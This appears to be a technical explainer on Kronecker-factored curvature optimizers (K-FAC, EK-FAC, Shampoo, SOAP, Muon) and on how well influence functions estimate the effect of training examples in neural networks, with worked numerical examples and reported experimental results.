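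## Kronecker-factored curvature, built to speed up training

Optimization researchers also needed such a description, because training methods that use curvature multiply the gradient by an inverse curvature matrix at every update. Martens and Grosse (2015) developed K-FAC in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* to make this multiplication practical for neural networks.

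At the time, the usual training method was stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It estimates the gradient on a small random batch of examples and moves the parameters a short way downhill, often with momentum, which carries over part of the previous move. SGD uses the same step size in every direction. Suppose the loss is quadratic with curvatures of 1.9 and 0.1, as in the two-pixel example. A step size above about 1.05 makes the parameters swing more and more widely along the steep direction. With a step size of 1, the distance to the minimum shrinks by only 10% per step, so removing 99% of it takes 44 steps. Dividing the gradient along each direction by the curvature in that direction reaches the minimum in one step.

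James Martens had brought this idea to deep networks in 2010 with Hessian-free optimization, which uses the same conjugate gradient method that Koh and Liang later used for influence. It typically needed about 100 updates, while methods with a diagonal approximation of the curvature needed 10,000 to 100,000. But each update could require hundreds of inner iterations, each of which took about as much computation as a gradient. The batch used to estimate the curvature also had to stay fixed during the inner iterations, so the method processed far less data than SGD in the same time. Diagonal approximations are easy to invert, but they ignore how parameters interact, and in practice they improved little on SGD with momentum. Martens and Grosse wanted an approximation that included these interactions and they could invert directly.

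### The natural gradient, the Fisher matrix and the Gauss-Newton Hessian

The Hessian itself is risky to use for training, because away from a minimum it can have negative eigenvalues, and dividing the gradient by a negative curvature moves the parameters in a direction that increases the loss. For example, suppose a network has one parameter θ, output θ² and loss ½(θ² − y)². At θ = 1 with the label y = 3.5, the gradient is −5, so the loss falls as θ rises. But the Hessian is −1, so Newton's method moves θ down by 5, to −4. The output becomes 16, and the loss rises from 3.1 to 78.

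The Gauss-Newton Hessian treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and keeps only the curvature of the loss. At θ = 1, the output θ² has a slope of 2 and the squared loss has a curvature of 1, which gives 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. The step now raises θ by 5/4, to 2.25, and the loss falls to 1.2. With many parameters, the formula is JᵀRJ, where J contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters and R is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. Squared error and cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, never curve downwards as the outputs change, so JᵀRJ has no negative eigenvalues. The formula leaves out the curvature of the outputs multiplied by the slope of the loss. In the example, this missing term is 2 × (−2.5) = −5, the difference between the full Hessian of −1 and the Gauss-Newton value of 4. It would be zero if the prediction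 matched the label.

The Fisher information matrix starts from probabilities. Most losses are negative log-probabilities. Squared error corresponds to a normal distribution centred on the output, and cross-entropy to the probabilities that a classifier gives its classes. To compute the Fisher matrix, draw a label for each training input from the model's own predicted distribution, take the gradient of the loss with that label, and average the outer products:

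F = E[∇L ∇Lᵀ].

In the one-parameter example, the sampled labels have mean 1 and variance 1. The gradient for a sampled label ŷ is 2(1 − ŷ), and its average square is 4, the same as the Gauss-Newton value.

Martens showed in 2014 that the Fisher matrix and the Gauss-Newton Hessian are equal when the loss is the negative log-probability of an exponential-family distribution and the network's outputs are that family's natural parameters. Squared error meets this condition. So does cross-entropy if the outputs are taken to be the scores that enter the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. For these losses, the curvature with respect to the outputs doesn't depend on the label, so it makes no difference whether the label comes from the data or from the model. Language models normally use a softmax and cross-entropy, so the two matrices are the same for them.

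Using the actual training labels in the outer products gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher. In the example it is (−5)² = 25, more than six times the Gauss-Newton curvature, because it also depends on how wrong the prediction is. Martens and Grosse found it worked less well, and K-FAC uses sampled labels instead.

The natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari proposed in 1998, is F⁻¹ times the ordinary gradient. It is the direction in which the loss changes fastest per unit of change in the model's predictions, rather than per unit of change in the parameters, as with the ordinary gradient. The change in predictions is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predicted distributions, which is about ½δᵀFδ for a small step δ. In the example, a step of δ moves the output by about 2δ, and the divergence is ½ × 4δ².

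For the usual losses, the Fisher matrix F equals the Gauss-Newton Hessian, so a natural-gradient step is also a Newton step with a safer curvature matrix. K-FAC can factor F because F is an average of outer products, and the link to Newton's method let Martens and Grosse borrow established techniques such as damping.

### Replacing one large matrix with two small ones

A layer with weight matrix W receives a vector of inputs a, including a constant 1 for the bias, and computes the weighted sums Wa. Backpropagation already computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to those sums. Raising the weight from input j to output i by a tiny amount changes the i-th sum by aⱼ times that amount, so the gradient for that weight is gᵢaⱼ. The gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product gaᵀ.

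The Fisher matrix contains the average product of the gradients on every pair of weights. For one weight from input j to output i and another from input l to output k, K-FAC uses the approximation

E[aⱼaₗ gᵢgₖ] ≈ E[aⱼaₗ] × E[gᵢgₖ].

It averages the inputs and the output gradients separately, as if aⱼaₗ and gᵢgₖ were independent. Two matrices contain all the averages this requires:

A = E[aaᵀ] and S = E[ggᵀ].

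The layer's part of the Fisher matrix is then approximately the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, which replaces each entry of A with that entry times the whole of S. The standard version of K-FAC also sets the entries for pairs of weights in different layers to zero, leaving one block for each layer.

The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. To apply it, arrange the gradient as a matrix V of the same shape as W and compute

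S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, let A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], S = diag(1, 0.5) and V be the identity matrix. The inverses are A⁻¹ = [[2/3, −1/3], [−1/3, 2/3]] and S⁻¹ = diag(1, 2), so the result is

[[2/3, −1/3], [−2/3, 4/3]].

Building the full 4-by-4 matrix A ⊗ S and solving the four equations gives the same numbers. The second row is larger because the curvature for the second output is half that for the first. The off-diagonal entries are nonzero, although the gradient was zero there, because the two inputs tend to be large together. Raising the first output's weight on the first input also affects examples where the second input is large, and the −1/3 partly offsets that effect. A diagonal approximation would have left both off-diagonal entries at zero.

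A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the curvature matrix has 10¹² entries. A and S together have 2 × 10⁶. At four bytes per entry, storing them takes 8 megabytes instead of 4 terabytes. Inversion takes on the order of 2 × 10⁹ operations instead of 10¹⁸. K-FAC also assigns a curvature to every direction, while the Arnoldi method keeps a few hundred directions at most. Each eigenvalue of A ⊗ S is the product of an eigenvalue of A and an eigenvalue of S, so two sets of 1,000 eigenvalues give all million, including those for the flat directions that matter most in the inverse.

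### How rough the approximation is

K-FAC replaces the average of a product with the product of the averages. The two are generally not equal, and Martens and Grosse doubted that the approximation would be exact under any realistic assumptions. The exact average for a pair of weights expands into 15 terms. Ten of them vanish because the labels come from the model's own predictions, which makes the output gradients uncorrelated with the inputs. Two more add up to K-FAC's approximation, and the last three are the error. These three measure interactions among three or four quantities beyond what their means and covariances imply. They are zero for jointly normal variables, but Martens and Grosse knew of no reason why a real network should be close to that case. Still, in a small digit classifier with hidden layers of 20 units, the factored matrix reproduced the coarse structure of the exact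 one.

Martens and Grosse separated the layers because, in the same classifier, the inverse of the Fisher matrix was mostly concentrated within layers and between neighbouring ones, even though the Fisher matrix had large entries between layers. Each row of an inverse covariance matrix gives, up to scale, the coefficients for predicting one variable from all the others by regression. The best predictors of the gradient on one weight are likely to be the gradients on other weights in the same layer. Once these are known, a gradient in a distant layer may add little, even if it correlates strongly with the one being predicted. Martens and Grosse also derived a version of K-FAC that includes interactions between neighbouring layers. It made 25% to 40% more progress per update, but each update took longer, and they judged that the simpler version was probably the better choice.

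K-FAC also makes training less sensitive to some arbitrary choices, such as the scale of the inputs. Ordinary gradient descent behaves differently if an image's pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, but an undamped K-FAC update has the same effect on the network's predictions in both cases. This update is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent on a version of the network in which every layer's inputs and output gradients are uncorrelated and have unit variance.

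### From Heskes's factorization to a working optimizer

The factorization had appeared fifteen years earlier in Heskes (2000), *On "Natural" Learning and Pruning in Multilayered Perceptrons*, which derived a layer-by-layer approximation of the Fisher matrix for fully connected networks. Heskes used the approximation for faster natural-gradient training and for more robust pruning, which removes weights that a network can do without. Martens and Grosse described this as the work closest to theirs, with a similar approximation and the same rule for inverting it. Their additions made it a reliable optimizer.

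Heskes computed S exactly, which becomes slow for networks with many outputs. K-FAC estimates it faster by drawing one random label per example and running backpropagation again with that label. In their experiments, Martens and Grosse did this for an eighth of each batch and added the results to running averages of A and S. The curvature estimate can therefore use many batches, unlike the estimate in Hessian-free optimization. They recomputed the inverses only every 20 updates because the curvature changed slowly.

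Damping also needed more work. Heskes added a fixed, hand-chosen constant to the diagonals of A and S. K-FAC adjusts this constant during training, and Martens and Grosse found that even the best constant at each step did not give good updates by itself. They therefore treated the result of the approximate inverse as a proposal Δ and corrected its length. With δ₀ as the previous update, the new one is

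αΔ + μδ₀.

K-FAC chooses α and μ to minimize a quadratic model of the loss that uses the exact Fisher matrix on the current batch. This requires only the products of that matrix with two vectors, which take little compute. The term μδ₀ is a form of momentum. If the loss were exactly quadratic and the gradients had no noise, the updates would be the steps of a conjugate gradient solver that uses the factored inverse to converge faster. Each update would then correspond to one iteration of the inner loop in Hessian-free optimization.

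### The 2015 experiments

Martens and Grosse tested K-FAC on three deep autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The images were handwritten digits (MNIST), drawn curves and faces. These autoencoders were a standard benchmark for optimizers because they were hard to train. Martens and Grosse compared K-FAC with SGD using a form of momentum that Ilya Sutskever, Martens and two colleagues had tuned for these problems in 2013. Both methods ran on one computer with a single graphics card.

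The first experiment on the MNIST problem varied the batch size. Doubling the batch tended to more than double K-FAC's progress per update, while SGD gained much less from larger batches. Gradient noise was apparently the main limit on K-FAC's progress, so in the main comparison its batches grew from 1,000 examples to the entire training set over 500 updates. SGD used a fixed batch of 250 or 500, whichever was faster on that problem.

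K-FAC needed orders of magnitude fewer updates than SGD on all three problems. Each update took longer, mostly because K-FAC used larger batches, but it was still much faster in computing time. Without momentum, K-FAC was not significantly faster than the baseline. This was a demanding comparison because the baseline still used momentum, and Sutskever, Martens and their colleagues had found SGD without momentum orders of magnitude slower on the same problems. Momentum alone doesn't explain K-FAC's advantage, since Martens and Grosse found that SGD did worse with K-FAC's type of momentum than with the conventional kind. The gain came from combining the approximate inverse with a type of momentum that corrects the inverse's errors over many updates.

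The experiments measured only training error, because the aim was to speed up training. The widest layers had about 2,000 units. The results are good evidence that A ⊗ S contains useful information about curvature, but much weaker evidence that multiplying once by its inverse is accurate, which an influence estimate requires.

### Correcting the eigenvalues

K-FAC's independence assumption can give the wrong curvature even for a layer with a single weight. Suppose the input is 1 and the output gradient is 2 for half the examples, and the values are swapped for the other half. The average square of each is 2.5, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. But the gradient on the weight is the product of the two, which is always 2, so its true average square is 4. Dividing by 6.25 instead of 4 makes the step 36% too small. If both values were 1 for half the examples and 2 for the other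 half, K-FAC would still give 6.25, but the true value would be 8.5. The estimate is too high when large inputs occur with small output gradients and too low when they occur with large ones.

*Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) introduced EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC), which keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but replaces its eigenvalues. In the single-weight example, EK-FAC stores the true value, 4.

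For a whole layer, the method finds the eigenvectors of A and S, which form the columns of the matrices U_A and U_S. It then expresses each example's gradient matrix V in those directions as U_SᵀVU_A and averages the square of each entry across examples. These averages are the new eigenvalues. To multiply a gradient by the inverse, the method rotates it into the eigenvector directions, divides each entry by its eigenvalue, and rotates it back.

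In the earlier 2-by-2 example, A has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and S has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. K-FAC divides the four rotated entries by the products 3, 1, 1.5 and 0.5, which gives the same result as S⁻¹VA⁻¹. The ratio between the first two products must equal the ratio between the last two, whatever the data. EK-FAC removes this constraint by measuring each of the four numbers separately. In a 1,000-by-1,000 layer, it replaces a million products formed from 2,000 eigenvalues with a million separate averages. This increases the layer's storage from about 2 × 10⁶ numbers to 3 × 10⁶, still a tiny fraction of the 10¹² in the full curvature matrix.

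EK-FAC also makes damping simpler, because it can add the same amount to every eigenvalue of the block. Adding 0.1 to the eigenvalues of both A and S instead raises the block's eigenvalues by different amounts. For example, 3 × 1 becomes 3.1 × 1.1, which is 0.41 larger, while 1 × 0.5 becomes 1.1 × 0.6, which is only 0.16 larger.

George and colleagues proved that EK-FAC approximates the layer's Fisher block at least as well as K-FAC, when the error is the sum of the squared differences between entries. Rotating the Fisher block and its approximation into the eigenvector directions doesn't change this sum. In those directions, both approximations are diagonal, so they make the same errors off the diagonal. EK-FAC has no error on the diagonal because it stores the rotated Fisher block's exact diagonal entries.

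The proof concerns the curvature matrix, but training and influence both use its inverse. Small eigenvalues dominate the inverse but contribute little to the squared error. George and colleagues pointed out that a better approximation of the matrix does not guarantee an update closer to the true natural gradient. The correction also does not fix errors in the eigenvectors or fill in the missing entries between layers.

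EK-FAC was practical for training because eigenvalues take much less computation to update than eigenvectors. George and colleagues recomputed the eigenvectors only occasionally and updated the eigenvalues with every batch. In one layer of an autoencoder, they computed the eigenvectors once and tracked each approximation's eigenvalues during training. K-FAC's eigenvalues quickly drifted away from the true ones, while EK-FAC's stayed much closer.

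The speed gains were smaller and depended on the network. On the MNIST autoencoder, EK-FAC lowered the training loss faster per pass through the data than K-FAC, and a version that used running averages was also faster in computing time. With a 34-layer image classifier, EK-FAC was faster on both measures. With an 11-layer classifier, smaller batches let K-FAC refresh its inverse more often and match EK-FAC in computing time. All these experiments used the empirical Fisher, so they don't directly test the version with sampled labels. Both methods were also sensitive to the learning rate and damping.

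### Shampoo, SOAP and Muon

Neither K-FAC nor EK-FAC became the standard way to train large models. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) recounts that simpler methods have largely overshadowed those that use curvature. The most common optimizer for language models is AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. This diagonal rescaling ignores interactions between parameters, but it is easy to split across thousands of processors because each parameter needs only its own history. Methods that use a layer's matrix structure need the whole matrix in one place.

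Several later optimizers kept the idea of two small matrices per layer. Shampoo uses only G, the gradient on the layer's weights for a whole batch. It keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, called L and R, and its update is

L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4).

Shampoo's L corresponds to K-FAC's S, and its R to K-FAC's A. Unlike K-FAC, Shampoo needs no sampled labels or separate record of the layer's inputs, so it is easier to add to existing training code.

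SOAP runs Adam, the method behind AdamW, in the directions given by the eigenvectors of L and R. In 2018, George and colleagues had suggested a close variant for future work, running Adam in K-FAC's eigenvector directions. Like EK-FAC, SOAP gets its directions from two small matrices and then measures the size of the gradient along each direction separately.

The two matrices take up a lot of memory when one side of a layer is much wider than the other. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, but the matrices have 1 million and 16 million entries, and SOAP stores their eigenvectors as well.

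Muon takes the running average of the gradient matrix and sets all its singular values, the amounts by which it stretches different directions, to approximately 1. For a gradient of diag(4, 1), the update is diag(1, 1). Shampoo without running averages gives the same update, because L and R are then both diag(16, 1), their inverse fourth roots are diag(½, 1), and 4 × ½ × ½ = 1. Muon is therefore related to the Kronecker-factored methods, although it stores no factors or other curvature.

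*Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* compares these optimizers on language models of up to 760 million parameters and proposes a cheaper relative of SOAP, FOAM. At the largest size, *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports these results, with memory and time given here relative to AdamW:

| Optimizer | Validation loss | Optimizer memory | Time per step |
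|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.847 | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | 2.806 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| SOAP | 2.791 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| FOAM | 2.796 | 2.25 | 1.17 |

SOAP's loss is 0.056 lower than AdamW's, so its model gives the correct next token about 6% more probability on average. Muon achieves nearly three quarters of that improvement with half AdamW's memory. SOAP's lead over Muon is small for an optimizer that takes twice as long per step.

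Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA made the comparison at a much larger scale. They trained models with between 8 billion and 72 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, though the larger models use only a few billion parameters for any one token. Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW, and its advantage grew with the batch size, as K-FAC's had in 2015. Both Muon and SOAP continued to train well with batches of 100 million tokens. In a direct comparison, a modified SOAP was slightly ahead of Muon for most of the run.

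Lower loss did not always bring better benchmark results. The 72-billion-parameter model averaged higher on coding tests when trained with Muon than with AdamW (63.5 against 59.0), but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). The Muon run also used batches twice as large, so the optimizer was not the only difference.

Standard SOAP failed at this scale. Its reference implementation recomputes the eigenvectors only about every ten steps and leaves out the current gradient when it does. This caused oscillations that eventually died down in a model with 621 million parameters, but with 8 billion parameters training diverged. Khona and colleagues fixed the problem by updating the eigenvectors at every step and including the current gradient. Martens and Grosse had recomputed their inverses only every 20 updates in small networks with little loss of quality, but infrequent updates can evidently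 make training diverge in a large network.

Muon has spread quickly among the largest models whose developers name their optimizer. In *Kimi K2*, the Kimi Team (2025) trained a 1-trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens using a modified Muon and reported no sudden jumps in the loss. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek-AI (2026) used Muon for a 1.6-trillion-parameter model and credited it with faster convergence and greater stability. For the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, Kimi (2026) used a version that updates each attention head independently. Speed per step is no longer a serious obstacle, since *DMuon* (2026) describes software that keeps Muon's step times within 2% of AdamW's on average. These projects show that Muon works at the largest scales, but they are not controlled tests of how much training it saves.

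K-FAC partly succeeded at its original purpose of speeding up training. It beat a well-tuned baseline on the problems of its time, and treating a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers has proved useful in models a million times larger. But the most widely adopted optimizer in this family stores neither A nor S.

Influence functions are computed on a finished model, whose parameters no longer change, so the curvature estimate can't go out of date. K-FAC's memory and computing time also matter much less, because they are needed once instead of at every training step. But any error in the inverse directly affects the influence scores, whereas in training, momentum and new gradients in later updates can make up for a poor approximation.

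## What the estimate means in a neural network

The classical influence formula requires three conditions: the loss has a single lowest point, training reaches it, and the loss curves upwards there in every direction. Logistic regression with a small penalty on large parameters meets all three, but neural networks usually meet none of them.

Large networks often have more parameters than training examples, so many settings fit the data equally well, and which one training finds depends partly on the starting point. Suppose a model has two parameters and starts at (0, 0). Example A has the loss ½(θ₁ − 1)² and example B has the loss ½(θ₂ − 1)². Training on both ends at (1, 1). Without B, every point with θ₁ = 1 is a minimum, and training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 0). But if we remove B only after training, continuing from (1, 1) changes nothing, because the model already fits A perfectly. The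 influence estimate for B is also zero, since B's gradient at (1, 1) is zero. Even a tiny weight on B would eventually bring θ₂ to 1, so the slope at full weight does not reflect the jump at weight zero, a problem that the median of the five numbers also had.

Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, to save computing time or avoid overfitting. The average gradient is then nonzero, and retraining without an example mixes the effect of removing it with the effect of training longer.

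Curvature can be zero in some directions, in which case the Hessian has no inverse. It can also be negative, and then the classical formula fails as Newton's method did in the earlier example with output θ². The formula predicts that giving a training example more weight moves θ away from the value that fits it.

### Tests on deeper networks

Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 came from a network with about 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether larger networks would do as well. They began with Iris, a data set of flower measurements small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly. They removed influential training examples one at a time, retrained from the parameters already found, and compared the actual and estimated changes by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the rankings agree perfectly. With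 weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the correlation was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse until they added damping, and the correlation was 0.51. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. LiSSA did only slightly worse than the exact Hessian here, so a better solver would not have helped much.

For image classifiers, they took the 40 training images with the most estimated influence on a test image. These are the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs:

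| Network | MNIST, test image with highest loss | MNIST, test image with median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Agreement is clearly worse in the deeper networks. But each figure rests on a single test image, and the pattern has exceptions. For example, VGG13 did better on CIFAR-10 without weight decay (0.73) than with it. Even the small network's good results depended on the choice of examples. Its correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and fell sharply when Basu and colleagues replaced the most influential training images with ones of low estimated influence.

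On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs and a 25.5-million-parameter ResNet-50, the correlations were below 0.15. But retraining was a poor standard at this scale. When Basu and colleagues trained for two more passes on all the data, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.68. The effect of removing one photograph would be hard to detect against a change of that size.

### Five sources of disagreement

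Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates were fairly accurate, but for a different quantity from the one Basu and colleagues had measured. They divided the disagreement with leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from scratch and retraining from the current parameters, as between (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the two-parameter example.
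- The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding λ to every eigenvalue of the curvature matrix has the same effect as penalizing the squared distance from the current parameters.
- The non-convergence gap is the effect of continuing unfinished training.
- The linearization error comes from following a tangent line instead of the true curve.
- The solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product only approximately, here with LiSSA.

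To measure them, Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. For each they trained a series of models, starting with ordinary retraining from scratch and bringing in one of the estimate's simplifications at each step. The size of a gap is the average distance between the outputs of two successive models on the training data:

| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
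|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small fully connected network, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

Only comparisons within a row mean much, because the models have different kinds of output. In the transformer, linearization and solver error make up about 5% of the total. This share is small, but the transformer is the only model in the table with visible linearization error and the one closest to a modern language model.

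A further experiment confirmed that the non-convergence gap hides a real effect of the example. Bae and colleagues continued training twice for the same time, once with the example and once without, and took the difference. This raised the Pearson correlation with the influence estimates from 0.44 to 0.92 on a small regression task and from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST.

### The proximal Bregman response function

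Bae and colleagues then wrote down an objective for which the current parameters θˢ are optimal, whether or not training has finished. With extra weight ε on example z, the proximal Bregman objective is

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The term with Dᵢ penalizes changes in the network's outputs f on the training data. If ℓᵢ(y) is the loss on example i at output y, the Bregman divergence is

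Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ).

This is the change in loss minus its linear approximation at the old output yˢ. For squared error it is ½(y − yˢ)², which has the old output as the target instead of the true label. For a softmax with cross-entropy, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, which the natural gradient also uses to measure how much predictions change.

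The term εL(z, θ) favours parameters that fit z better. The last term, with damping λ, keeps the parameters close to their old values. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) describes how the parameters that minimize this objective change with ε.

At the minimum the gradient is zero. Let Jᵢ contain the slopes of the outputs on example i with respect to the parameters. Then

(1/n) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ[∇ℓᵢ(yᵢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yᵢˢ)] + ε∇L(z, θ) + λ(θ − θˢ) = 0.

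At ε = 0 the solution is θˢ. Now differentiate with respect to ε at that point, and write r for the rate at which θ moves. The bracket is zero at θˢ, so any change in Jᵢ is multiplied by zero and disappears. What remains of the sum is the average of JᵢᵀRᵢJᵢ times r, where Rᵢ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. This average is the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, so Gr + ∇L(z, θˢ) + λr = 0, and

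r = −(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θˢ).

In the example with output θ², where the gradient is −5 and G is 4, θ now moves towards the value that fits the example. For ε = 0.1 and no damping, the formula predicts θ = 1.125, and the true minimum of the objective is at 1.108.

Optimization researchers had adopted the Gauss-Newton matrix G as a safe substitute for the Hessian, but in the PBRF, G + λI is the exact curvature of the new objective at θˢ. Using G therefore changed what influence measures, and it would also make influence practical to compute for large models. Roger Grosse worked on both lines of research, developing K-FAC with Martens and later working with Bae on the PBRF.

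The estimates match this new target well. For a small fully connected network on MNIST, their Spearman correlation was 0.99 with the PBRF, 0.35 with retraining from the current parameters, and 0.01 with retraining from scratch. For ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.76, 0.09 and −0.06. The weakest correlation with the PBRF was 0.52, for LeNet. The retraining correlations are lower than those Basu and colleagues found for similar networks, partly because Bae and colleagues removed random examples instead of the most influential ones.

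### What damping does to a score

Koh and Liang added a damping term λ so that the inverse Hessian would exist. In the PBRF, λ is part of the definition, so changing it changes the quantity being estimated. Damping multiplies the response in a direction with curvature h by h/(h + λ), which has little effect when h is much larger than λ but nearly eliminates the response when h is much smaller.

For the earlier pair of two-pixel images, the product of their gradients with the inverse Hessian in between is −2.8 without damping, −1.2 with λ = 0.1 and +0.03 with λ = 2. The estimated effect of one image on the other therefore changes from harmful to slightly helpful. As λ grows further, the curvature matters less and the ranking approaches that of a plain dot product between gradients.

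Bae and colleagues found that stronger damping reduces linearization and solver error but widens the proximity gap. An estimate can therefore agree better with the PBRF just because a larger λ lets the parameters move less. Stopping LiSSA early also implicitly adds damping, so the number of solver steps affects what a score means.

### What the new target leaves out

The PBRF describes a small adjustment to a finished model. It can't show that an example early in training helped to form a circuit (a group of connected units that together carry out some computation) or led the network to reorganize its internal representations. A model trained without the example might have developed differently from the start, but the PBRF objective keeps the outputs close to those of the model trained with it.

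Bae and colleagues argue that most uses of influence functions don't need exact retraining effects. In one test, they gave random labels to a tenth of the MNIST images they used. Over 80% of the wrong labels were among the 20% of images with the highest PBRF scores for influence on their own loss. Their argument is reasonable for finding errors in data, but weaker for a developer who wants to know whether the next model, trained from scratch, will still misbehave if a set of documents is left out. Ignoring the non-convergence gap is easy to justify, but the warm-start gap, which was nearly as large in the transformer, is part of the effect this developer wants to predict.

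### Training runs that differ by chance

Part of the warm-start gap may still be noise. Two runs on identical data give different models if the initial parameters or the batch order differ. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a trained model as one draw from a distribution, and defines an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is left out of training.

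On this view, leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Suppose removing an example raises the average loss on a query by 0.01, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. It would take about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors. The difference between a single pair of runs would mostly reflect chance, so a low correlation with it is weak evidence about the quality of an influence estimate.

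The definition also covers effects that an average misses. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. On MNIST, they used influence functions to choose images whose removal would make the results less variable, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

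They also derived the influence formula without assuming a unique minimum. Their starting point was unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example's weight through every step of training. Let r be the rate at which the parameters change as the weight falls, η the step size and g the example's gradient. With the full data set in each batch, one training step changes r to

(I − ηH)r + ηg.

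With η = 1 this is LiSSA's recursion, and its fixed point satisfies Hr = g, or r = H⁻¹g. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that with random batches and shrinking steps, r approaches the influence formula plus a component along flat directions. The proof assumes that training converges quickly enough to a local minimum and that the example's gradient has no component along the flat directions there. On a concrete-strength data set, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat component had little effect.

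This helps explain why the formula works in neural networks, but two limits remain. Training of large language models usually stops well short of a minimum, and r is still a derivative, so it would not capture the jump from (1, 1) to (1, 0) in the two-parameter example.

### Groups of examples

Removing many examples at once gives a stronger signal than removing one, and is often more relevant in practice, for instance when a developer considers dropping a whole data source. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested summed influence scores on logistic regression models for five data sets. For each data set, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Most groups consisted of examples likely to affect the model in similar ways, such as those that shared a feature or had a large influence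 on the same test point.

The estimated and actual effects had Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the estimates were often much too small, mainly because, as with the five numbers, they use the curvature of the full data. Koh and colleagues proved that this pattern holds in special cases, such as removing several copies of one example, and gave counterexamples showing that it does not always hold. The good rankings may not carry over to neural networks. Koh and colleagues used models with a single minimum, and Bae and colleagues found that linearization error in a neural network rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the data.

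Adding up individual influences also ignores interactions between examples. Suppose a query's loss is at its minimum with a curvature of 1, and removing either of two examples moves the parameter by 0.1 in the same direction. Each removal alone raises the loss by 0.005, but removing both raises it by 0.02, twice the sum. If the two shifts had opposite signs, they would cancel. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for each pair of examples by including the curvature of the target function. When selecting training data, one can then judge each candidate given the examples already chosen, which avoids counting the same benefit twice.

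### When no single removal matters

An influence ranking always has a top entry, even if removing that example would not visibly change the output. Zheng Dai and David Gifford found that this is common in image generators. Their paper, *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, appeared in *Nature Communications* in August 2026, and MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes the work.

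Dai and Gifford avoided both retraining and approximation by building a generator out of many components, each trained on a different slice of the data. To remove an image, they switched off every component trained on it. They could then regenerate a picture with each training image, or each artist's work, removed in turn. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) shows a case with 744 artists. The distance between the original picture and the most different regenerated version is the most that any one removal could have changed the picture.

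They trained 24 of these generators on between 256 and more than 160,000 images. The distance shrank steadily as the data grew, and with large data sets they could often remove any single image, or all of an artist's work, without changing the output. A generator made of many parts might dilute individual images more than an ordinary one, so they also trained 1,282 separate models at small scale and saw the same decline. The decline persisted when they removed a constant share of the data, so the shrinking fraction that each image makes up can't be the only cause.

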